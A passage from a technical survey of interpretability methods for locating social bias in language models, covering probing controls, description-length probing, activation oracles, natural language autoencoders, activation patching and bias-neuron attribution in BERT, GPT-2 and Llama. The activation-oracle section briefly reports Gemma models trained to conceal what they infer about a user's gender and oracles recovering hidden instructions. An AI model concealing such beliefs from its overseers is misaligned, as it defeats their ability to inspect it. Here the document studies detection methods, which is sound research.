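*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that used prompts in place of a separate classifier reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* attributed the conflict to a faulty assumption behind control tasks. A random tag depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word already contain the information the probe needs.

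Control tasks remain in use, and newer ones target a particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will work. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. Each probe was scored by the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

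### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort needed to achieve it. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, each label would take −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. This is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at 0.9. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the measure must also count the bits needed to convey it.

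One way to include that cost is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first 0.1% without any probe. She and Bob each train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels:

codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block, using the probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of possible labels. If the activations contain a clear pattern, the probe learns it early and the labels in the remaining blocks take few bits to encode.

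On ELMo's first layer, a large probe scored 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on random tags, but the codelengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. A second method, which explicitly includes the probe's weights in the codelength, gave 85 and 470 kilobits. At the layer that only looks up word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%), although the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of them, while codelength ranked them correctly in all ten.

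Researchers often report compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe, divided by the codelength. If there are two equally likely labels, sending each one without a probe takes one bit, so a compression of 4 means that each label takes a quarter of a bit on average with the probe.

### Does readable gender go with biased behaviour?

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, used compression to test whether the gender information in a model correlates with the bias in its answers. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on ordinary and debiased data for tasks including predicting a person's occupation from a short biography. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often the model was right about women than about men, and correlated this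 gap with the percentage of women in it. A correlation of 0 means the gap is unrelated to the stereotype.

| Training data | Gender compression | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by dropping biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

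The model trained on fewer biographies was the clear success judged by its answers, but a probe could extract gender from it about as easily as from the original. Orgad and colleagues suspected that only the last layer, which turns RoBERTa's representation into an occupation, had become less biased. When they froze the rest of the model and retrained that layer on the original data, the bias rose from 0.32 to 0.70, almost its original level. Training only the last layer on balanced data, with RoBERTa left unchanged, also reduced the bias, which supports their explanation.

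However, not every measure of bias recovered. One measure compares the true occupations of women and men to whom the model assigned the same occupation. Retraining raised it only from 1.22 to 1.32 for the model trained on fewer biographies, while the original model scored 9.70 after the same retraining.

The second task was coreference, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy", a biased model tends to choose the secretary. Bias here is the difference in performance between sentences that fit the stereotype and those that contradict it. Compression accounted for 82% of the variation in this bias across models. The occupation measure in the table accounted for 5%, which rose to 30% after retraining. However, the 82% comes from only four kinds of training data. The two that included gender-swapped sentences gave low compression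 and low bias, and the other two gave high values of both, so the figure largely reflects the difference between training with and without gender-swapped sentences.

The two probes also measured different things. For biographies, the label was the person's actual gender, which words such as "she" and "husband" usually reveal. This is group recognition, and even a RoBERTa with random weights reached a compression of 5.61. For coreference, Orgad and colleagues hid the pronouns, labelled each profession with its stereotypical gender, and tested the probe on professions it had not seen. This is much closer to measuring a social association, which may be one reason the result tracked bias better. Before any training on coreference, RoBERTa's compression was 0.96, meaning the probe did slightly worse than random guessing. Training on ordinary coreference data raised it to 1.98. RoBERTa may have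 encoded the stereotype from the start, but in a form that a probe couldn't learn from so few professions.

### Political perspective in three chatbots

Probes can also place a group or a person on a scale. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) studied Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 US politicians (the president and everyone who served in Congress between 2019 and 2021) and recorded the model's activations just before it wrote the statement. The label was the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

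Kim and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on every attention head, which meant 1,024 probes for Llama (32 heads in each of 32 layers). They tested each probe on politicians it had not seen. For the best head in each model, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was between 0.846 and 0.861. The most predictive heads were mainly in the middle layers. Nonlinear probes did no better. With shuffled scores, the correlation fell to about 0.15. It probably stayed above zero because the best of a thousand heads will show some correlation by chance.

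A correlation of 0.85 doesn't show that the probe found a fine-grained scale, because party membership alone could produce it. If two parties were the same size and their scores didn't overlap, a probe that detected only party would reach a rank correlation of 0.87. Kim and colleagues also worry that the models may have memorised the published scores of named politicians.

Kim and colleagues tested this by applying the same probes, without retraining, to prompts asking for statements by 400 news outlets. The predictions from the 32 best heads correlated with human ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.798 for Llama, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. News outlets don't vote in Congress, so memorised voting scores can't explain these correlations. The probes also gave sensible word-by-word readings of essays on immigration and abortion, although the researchers checked these only by inspection.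 Adding the probes' directions to the activations moved the models' text to the left or right.

These results concern the political voice a model is imitating, not opinions of its own. They also rely on a single scale from liberal to conservative. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, object that a single axis can mix up different concepts, so they probe several dimensions. A probe for "hostile to immigrants" could similarly be detecting "conservative" instead.

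### Describing activations in words

An ordinary probe can only find a property that someone has thought of and labelled. Newer methods use a language model to read the activations and describe them in words.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model, called oracles, to answer questions about the original model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the software adds an activation from the original model to the oracle's residual stream, rescaled to match the length of the residual stream vector already there. The training set of about a million examples included yes-or-no questions, questions about hidden instructions, and predictions of the words before or after the activation.

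One test close to the problem of social associations used versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to treat the user as a woman or as a man while denying that they knew the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender more often than any earlier method that examined the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues also trained an oracle only on questions about hidden instructions, and it was right 91% of the time with the best training setting but 65% with the second best. In a different test, the full oracle found a secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals.

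The oracles were much weaker at retrieving facts about people. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies that covered details such as country of origin and favourite food, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only the person's name. Oracles for the three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when prompted normally. Oracles also tend to guess, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

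*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a further problem, text inversion, in which an oracle may reconstruct the original text from an activation and answer from that text. This is especially a problem for studying stereotypes, because an oracle asked about the activation at "nurse" could recover the word and then answer "a woman" from its own association between the two. The problem resembles Hewitt and Liang's worry that a probe might learn the task by itself, except that an oracle has already learned the stereotype.

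Natural language autoencoders describe activations in words, without needing questions or labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together at Anthropic. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the squared distance between the two activations. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals, whereas always predicting the average activation would capture none. The descriptions often mentioned traits of the user that the conversation implied, including gender and occupation, so the method could reveal an association that nobody had thought to test.

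The descriptions also contain many false statements. According to Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in the forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recur at neighbouring words are more reliable. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) notes that the rate of false claims did not fall with training.

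The experiments in the post suggest why. Before the main training, the describing model learns from summaries written by Claude. The researchers trained one autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B with normal summaries and another with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. The first captured 70% of the variance in the activations and the second 68%, yet only 7.6% of the claims in the first one's descriptions were plausible, and 0.7% in the second's. A few correct words may account for most of the reconstruction. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder whose starting summaries covered only the end of the text still captured 67% of the variance. A description can therefore contain enough to rebuild the activation at "nurse" and still be wrong about whether the model represents the nurse as a woman.

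## Causal mediation and patching trace an association to model components

To find out whether GPT-2 uses the gender information that a probe detects at "nurse", a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the pronoun changes. Language models suit this kind of experiment unusually well because a researcher can run a model twice on the same sentence and change only the activation, so any change in the output must come from it. Medical researchers have to compare groups of patients because they can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it.

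Vig and colleagues took their method, causal mediation analysis, from research on cause and effect. In their illustration, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease directly and also indirectly through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In GPT-2, changing a word of the prompt corresponds to giving the drug, the pronoun to the patient's health, and a neuron or an attention head to the aspirin.

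### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect measures what happens when the word itself changes. After "The man said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 31.5% and "she" about 2.4%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" therefore moves the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to about 13.1:

total effect = 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

An effect of zero would mean that the change of word made no difference.

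To find one neuron's indirect effect, the researcher runs GPT-2 on "The man said that" and records the neuron's activation at "man". The researcher then runs "The nurse said that", replaces the neuron's activation at "nurse" with the recorded value, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect would be 0.21 ÷ 0.14 − 1 = 0.5. For an attention head, Vig and colleagues replace the attention weights instead. The direct effect measures how much of the change reaches the pronoun without passing through the neuron. To find it, the researcher runs the "man" prompt but keeps the neuron at its "nurse" value.

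These effects mix social association with group recognition, because "man" is male by definition. If the stereotype about nurses vanished and the ratio rose to 1, the effect would be only about 6. The rest of the 92.6 reflects GPT-2's recognition that "man" refers to a male.

### Bias effects in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues studied neurons, meaning single coordinates of a word's vector, using 2,873 prompts like the nurse sentence, which they made by filling 17 templates with 169 professions. They studied attention heads using sentences from two collections, Winobias and Winogender, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One sentence begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and measured how the ratio of the two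 continuations' probabilities changed.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Total effect, professions | Total effect, Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, random weights | 117 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| GPT2-distil | 82 | 130.9 | 0.12 |
| GPT2-small | 117 | 112.3 | 0.25 |
| GPT2-medium | 345 | 116.0 | 0.77 |
| GPT2-large | 774 | 96.9 | 0.75 |
| GPT2-xl | 1,558 | 225.2 | 1.05 |

On Winobias the effect mostly grew with model size, while on professions only the largest model stood out. For the Winobias figures, the researchers dropped sentences with negative or small positive effects, keeping 87 of 160 for GPT2-small. With all sentences included, the effect falls to 0.12 for GPT2-small and 0.66 for GPT2-xl, but it still tends to rise with size. The averages for professions also combine very different effects, which in GPT2-small were 129.4 for stereotypically female professions and 15.2 for stereotypically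 male ones.

A few heads accounted for most of the effect. In GPT2-small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect on Winobias as changing all of them. The first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. One head in layer 5 attended directly to the person the stereotype favours, another in the same layer attended to the words just after that person, and a head in layer 4 attended to the other person. In the larger versions of GPT-2, 6% to 8% of heads were enough. In the version with random weights, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads.

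Neurons gave a similar result, but in different layers. Changing about 4% of GPT2-small's neurons matched the effect of changing all of them, and 57% of that 4% were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Many of the other 96% reduced the effect. The embeddings' importance is partly a result of the method, because overwriting every coordinate of the embedding of "nurse" with the values for "man" is the same as typing "man".

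Vig and colleagues also tested whether neurons and attention heads act together. The separate effects of GPT2-small's neurons added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3, so they concluded that neurons reinforce one another. For heads, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect in every model, which suggested that heads work mostly independently.

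Measuring effects as a ratio may explain much of this contrast. If 50 neurons each independently multiplied the ratio by 1.1, their separate effects would add up to 5, but their joint effect would be 1.1⁵⁰ − 1, or about 116. The neurons would seem to reinforce each other strongly even though they don't interact. Heads have far smaller effects, and for small effects, multiplying the factors gives nearly the same result as adding the effects.

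The effect was also concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right. In BERT, whether it was concentrated depended on how the researchers scored the two-word continuations. They tested neurons in five models besides GPT-2, and none showed GPT-2's pattern of a strong effect in the embeddings followed by a rapid drop.

### Activation patching in three runs

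Later researchers mostly call this kind of experiment activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt, "The nurse said that", and save the activations.
2. Run a corrupted prompt, "The man said that", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with the saved one.

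The component can be a neuron, a head, a whole feed-forward block, or the residual stream at one word position. The score shows how much of the original behaviour the replacement restores:

score = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the measure is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". The probabilities above give 1.98 for the nurse prompt and −2.57 for the man prompt, a difference of 4.55. If restoring one head raised the measure from −2.57 to −1.66, the score would be 0.91 ÷ 4.55 = 0.2. A negative score would mean that restoring the head lowered the logit of "she" relative to "he".

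Vig and colleagues patched in the other direction, from "man" into "nurse". According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), restoring a clean activation tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two heads both carry "female" from "nurse" to the last word, and either is enough to produce "she". Restoring either head brings "she" back, but corrupting only one changes nothing because the other still works. A researcher who only corrupted heads one at a time would therefore miss both.

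### The corrupted prompt and the measure change the result

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embedding of the key word instead of replacing the word. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. With noise, the feed-forward blocks of GPT2-xl showed a clear peak of importance around layer 16. When they replaced "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", the peak was much weaker. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

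Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into internal states that ordinary text never produces. Their evidence comes from sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT2-small should complete with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and on clean prompts they put 0.58 of their attention on it. When the names were swapped, the heads kept this pattern with the roles reversed. Noise made them divide their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that guide them then repaired the output only about half as well as after a swap. They therefore recommend replacing words rather than adding noise where possible.

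The choice of replacement also determines what the experiment traces. Changing which names appeared in the sentence revealed all three main name-copying heads with almost every technique, while changing only the repeated name missed most of them. For the nurse sentence, replacing "nurse" with "man" traces everything the model does with gender. Replacing it with "doctor" is closer to a test of the stereotype, since neither "nurse" nor "doctor" has a gender by definition. A component that represents gender in general could still score highly, though.

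The choice of measure matters because a probability can't fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted prompt left the right name with a probability of 0.03, so a head that worked against that name could lower its probability by at most 0.03. The logit difference detected one such head that probability missed. Taking the difference also cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally, as in contrastive attribution.

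Researchers sometimes restore several neighbouring layers at once because restoring a single layer has little effect. Zhang and Nanda found that this typically raised the peak by at least 20% over the sum of the separate effects. A high score for a window of five layers therefore doesn't show that the middle layer matters by itself.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass:

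estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × ∂(measure)/∂(activation)

This method applies gradient times input inside the network, replacing the input with the difference between two activations. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies the formula to the residual stream at each layer, comparing questions that should produce a correct answer with versions that should produce a stereotyped one.

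Edge attribution patching scores the connections, or edges, between components. Each edge runs from one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. An edge's score is the difference in the first component's output between the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient at the second component's input. Scoring every edge again takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, even though there are far more edges than components. A head that sends gender information to one feed-forward block and punctuation to another would get a separate score for each connection. Chandna and colleagues have used edge attribution patching to trace social bias.

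Both methods assume that the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the output is x² and a patch moves x from 1 to 3. The true change is 9 − 1 = 8, but the gradient at x = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. The gradient can also be almost zero where the patch starts, as when softmax has pushed an attention weight close to its limit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that attribution patching misses effects in such cases.

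Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 15% and 22% of the range of true effects on sentences like the one about John and Mary, and between 42% and 69% on recalling facts. Linking a profession to a gender probably has more in common with recalling a fact than with copying a name, so the errors in research on stereotypes may be closer to the larger figures. However, Zhang and Wang corrupted the factual prompts with a random word, which may have disrupted the models more than a change of profession would.

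Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch, and the shape of the nonlinear function at the patched neuron hardly predicted it. Zhang and Wang correct for this by adding a second-order term, which costs one more backward pass:

½ × (change in activation)² × (second derivative of the measure)

For x² this is ½ × 4 × 2 = 4, exactly the missing amount. On the sentences about names, splitting the patch into five such steps cut GPT-2's error from 18% to 3%. In Pythia-410M, where the patches were unusually large, a single step raised the error from 22% to 47%, and five steps reduced it to 18%.

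Attribution patching often ranks components well despite these errors. On the names task in GPT-2, it recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads, but it ranked the seventh most important head 27th. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the method's error on GPT-2. But *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects in a robot-control model. A careful researcher uses the estimates to choose candidates and then patches them exactly.

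### Feed-forward blocks and heads in larger models

Prakash and Lee (2024), in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, combined the two methods in this way on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They proposed that early feed-forward blocks derive a gender from the profession and attention heads then copy it to the end of the sentence, where the model chooses the pronoun. To represent the opposite gender, they used another stereotyped profession, "nanny" or "wrestler", so no word in the comparison was male or female by definition.

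Replacing the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in layers 1 to 5 at the profession word reversed the order of "he" and "she" in 75% of samples for Llama 3 and 73% for Mistral, but in fewer for Llama 2. Patching the feed-forward blocks from layer 21 upwards at the last word reversed the order in at most 7% of samples. The gender of the pronoun in these models therefore depends on early processing of the profession.

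The patch may have replaced the profession along with its gender. Prakash and Lee checked this by letting each patched model continue 20 sentences. The pronoun switched in all relevant cases for Llama 3 and Mistral, and in 80% for Llama 2. But the text was still clearly about the original profession in only 40% of cases for Llama 3, 55% for Mistral and 75% for Llama 2. If the patch turns a sentence about an officer into one about a nanny, the stereotype predicts "she", so the experiment hasn't separated the stereotype from the profession word.

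The evidence about heads is weaker. Prakash and Lee used attribution patching to select up to 100 heads for each sample, but patching those heads never reversed the order of the pronouns. They then patched every head in each layer containing a selected head. In Llama 3, this covered 15 layers on average and reversed the order in 80% of samples. Only attention can carry information from the profession to the last word, so blocking most of it over so many layers was almost bound to change the pronoun. The result confirms that the information travels through attention but doesn't identify particular heads that copy bias.

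Prakash and Lee also examined a stereotype that involves no profession. Llama 3 tends to complete "Washing the dishes is the duty of the" with words such as "wife". When they replaced the output of the layer 1 feed-forward block at "dishes" with its output for "car", the most likely completions became words such as "owner", "driver" and "man". This result agrees with their account, but it comes from a single sentence.

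*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested gender, race and profession stereotypes from StereoSet on four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It compared pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The researchers added noise to the group word, here "Italy", then restored activations at that word. The table shows how much of the preference for gender stereotypes lost to the noise was recovered by each restoration, as a share, in the models before instruction training. The last two columns restore only the feed-forward or only the attention outputs, across the first three layers (four for Qwen).

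| Model | Whole state after the first layer | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

The Llama and Pythia results fit Prakash and Lee's account, in which early feed-forward blocks are responsible for the association. In Qwen, restoring attention outputs recovered just as much as restoring feed-forward outputs, and in OLMo, restoring either one alone recovered little. Findings about the roles of attention heads and feed-forward blocks in one model family therefore may not hold in another.

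The noise also removed only part of the preference. In OLMo, the stereotyped gender sentences had an average advantage of 0.241 in log-probability per token, and noise on the group word reduced it by 0.096, or 40%. The other 60% may be unrelated to the group. For example, a model may prefer "lazy" to "diligent" because "lazy" is more common. The shares in the table describe only the part that the noise removed.

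Yahia and colleagues then compared three of the models with their instruction-trained versions. The recovery curves differed by at most 0.17. Patching in activations from the other version worked almost as well as using a model's own, with a difference of at most 0.024 at the group word in the first layer. Instruction training seems to leave these associations roughly where earlier training put them, at least in models this small.

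Patching can also test the effect of style. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced activations from prompts in a style associated with women with those from matching prompts in a style associated with men. Replacing activations in layers 0 to 7 had the strongest effect, and a probe detected the style best at layer 5. The experiment measured changes in the whole distribution of next words, including harmless ones, so the result locates sensitivity to style more than bias.

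### Learning which components and weights matter

Patching components one at a time can miss combinations, and, as with Shapley values, there are too many combinations to try them all. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead train a score for each component while the model's weights stay fixed. The scores start at zero. At each training step, the software picks a random number k of components to keep and turns each score s into a value between 0 and 1:

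mask = σ(s + c)

The software chooses c so that the masks add up to k. For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −1, the masks are about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10 if k is 1, and 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41 if k is 2. A component with a mask of 0.68 gets 68% of its normal activation and 32% of its activation on the other prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model still gives its original answer. Because k keeps changing, a single ranking has to work for both small and large sets. Each set contains the smaller ones, like the Russian dolls the method is named after.

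Arora and colleagues tested the ranking on a public benchmark for finding important components. The method scored 5.6 on average, against 1.95 for the next best entry, although a set of components can raise the main score by pushing the model beyond its original preference. None of the tasks concerned social groups, but the paper's comparison of methods is still relevant to them. The weaker gradient methods gave different results from the new one mainly for feed-forward blocks, and much less for attention heads. If early feed-forward blocks derive gender from a profession, gradient estimates may be least reliable for the components that matter most to bias researchers.

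The same procedure can rank weights. In place of two prompts, it uses two versions of a model, such as one before and one after instruction training. The masks now mix the two sets of weights:

mixed weights = first version + mask × (second version − first version)

Each mask covers one row of a weight matrix, such as the weights leading into a single feed-forward neuron. The paper reports that one behaviour an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned in instruction training depended largely on 1% of its weights. Such a result is direct evidence of where a model stores a behaviour, which patching activations can't provide.

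Only weights that differ between two versions of a model can explain a difference in their behavior, so the choice of versions matters. Yahia and colleagues found that instruction training changed stereotyped preferences only modestly, so a base model and its chat version are a poor pair for locating the link between nurses and "she". Comparing the same model before and after training that weakened the link would be more informative.

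## Neuron attribution looks for individual bias neurons

Patching a whole feed-forward block doesn't show which of its thousands of neurons matter. Llama-3.1-8B has about 458,000 feed-forward neurons. If only a few of them linked nurses with "she", a developer could switch those off without changing the rest of the model.

Feed-forward blocks contain about two thirds of a transformer's weights, so they are a natural place to look for bias neurons. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) describes each neuron as a memory. The weights leading into the neuron are its key, and the vector it adds to the residual stream is its value. The better the text matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds.

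To see what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia and collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every neuron's texts. The patterns usually involved wording in the lower layers, such as text ending in "substitutes", and were more often topics in the upper layers, such as television programmes. The researchers also converted each value into scores for the words in the vocabulary. In the upper layers, the highest-scoring word matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest example for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

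However, a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word did not match the top word of any of its neurons. These results suggest that many neurons are interpretable, but not that each association has its own neuron.

Recent work also supports studying neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with the units of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject.

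### Knowledge neurons

The search for bias neurons grew out of research on factual knowledge in language models. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each neuron's contribution to the probability of the right answer. They computed the scores with integrated gradients, varying the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value on that prompt.

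A high score can also come from a neuron that responds to grammar or wording. Dai and colleagues therefore wrote several prompts for each fact and kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on most of the prompts. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. They had adjusted the cutoff to leave between two and five, so the small number is partly a result of their choice.

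Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared 0.09. Researchers disagree about whether such neurons store facts or only help to express them.

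*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) adapts this method to stereotypes in several versions of BERT. In the smaller models, the search took about three and a half minutes for each type of bias.

### From one answer to a gap between groups

Unlike a fact with one right answer, a bias is a difference between the probabilities of two answers. In the sentence "The gender of this lonely person is ___", for example, one neuron might raise the probabilities of "female" and "male" from 0.10 to 0.30 each. It would score 0.20 for either answer, although it creates no gap between them and may only detect that the sentence needs a word for a gender. A second neuron might raise "female" by 0.05 and lower "male" by 0.05. It would score only 0.05 for "female" but create a gap of 0.10.

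Liu and colleagues therefore apply integrated gradients to the gap itself, a method they call integrated gap gradients, or IG²:

IG² = ā × ∫₀¹ ∂G(αā)/∂a dα, where G = |P(group 1) − P(group 2)|

Here a is the neuron's activation, ā is its normal value on the prompt, and α rises from 0 to 1. The formula changes one neuron and lets the rest of the network compute as usual, so G depends only on that neuron's activation. Adding up the slope of G from 0 to ā gives the total change in G:

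IG² = G(ā) − G(0)

The score is the gap with the neuron on minus the gap with it off, which a researcher could also measure by ablating the neuron. Suppose that G = 0.05 + 0.03a² and the normal activation is 2. The gap is 0.17 with the neuron on and 0.05 with it off, so the exact score is 0.12. Liu and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps. Here the slope is 0.06a, and the steps fall at activations of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2:

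(2 ÷ 20) × 0.06 × (0.1 + 0.2 + … + 2.0) = 0.1 × 0.06 × 21 = 0.126

The estimate is 5% too high because each step uses the slope at its end, where this curve is steepest.

Following the formula literally would take 20 gradient calculations for each neuron, which is slower than ablating it. For knowledge neurons, that would be over 6.6 million calculations for a fact with nine prompts, but Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds, so their software almost certainly scales all the neurons in a layer together. The scores then add up to the effect of ablating the whole layer at that word position, and a single neuron's score may differ from the effect of ablating that neuron alone. In the earlier example of x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), removing either feature reduces the output from 6 to 0, but scaling both together gives each a score of 3.

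Liu and colleagues call the gap a "logits gap", but their formula subtracts probabilities. In the nurse sentence, the gap between "she" and "he" is 19.3 percentage points. If switching off a neuron halved both probabilities, the gap would fall to about 9.7 points and the neuron would receive a high score. But the difference between the logits would stay the same, and "she" would still be about seven times as likely as "he". IG² can therefore also select neurons that merely make the model more likely to use a word for either group.

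The absolute value does not show which group the model favours. If a neuron changes a lead of 0.10 for "female" into a lead of 0.10 for "male", G stays at 0.10 and the exact score is zero. Two neurons that widen the gap in opposite directions can also get the same score.

### Bias neurons in BERT and RoBERTa

Liu and colleagues built 193,800 prompts by combining 17 templates, 600 adjectives and 19 pairs of groups, such as female and male, Muslim and Catholic, and driver and doctor. The adjectives were 100 negative and 100 positive words, each in its basic, comparative and superlative forms, such as "lazy", "lazier" and "laziest". The researchers selected every neuron that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron.

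They first tested the selected neurons in FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on counter-stereotypical text. For gender and negative adjectives, setting the neurons' activations to zero narrowed the gap by 23%, and doubling them widened it by 29%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect, so the result depends on which neurons are chosen. But IG² selects neurons by their estimated effect on the gap, so the test mostly confirms that the estimates were roughly right.

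StereoSet is a more independent test because its sentences were not used to select the neurons. Liu and colleagues compared IG² with Union_IG, which runs ordinary integrated gradients for each group separately and switches off all the neurons it finds. Each cell in the table gives the stereotype score, ideally 50, followed by the language modelling score, ideally 100.

| Model | Unchanged | Union_IG neurons off | IG² neurons off |
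|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.93 / 87.29 | 51.01 / 31.47 | 52.78 / 86.64 |
| RoBERTa | 62.46 / 91.70 | 53.82 / 30.61 | 57.43 / 91.39 |
| FairBERTa | 58.62 / 91.90 | 52.27 / 37.36 | 53.44 / 91.05 |

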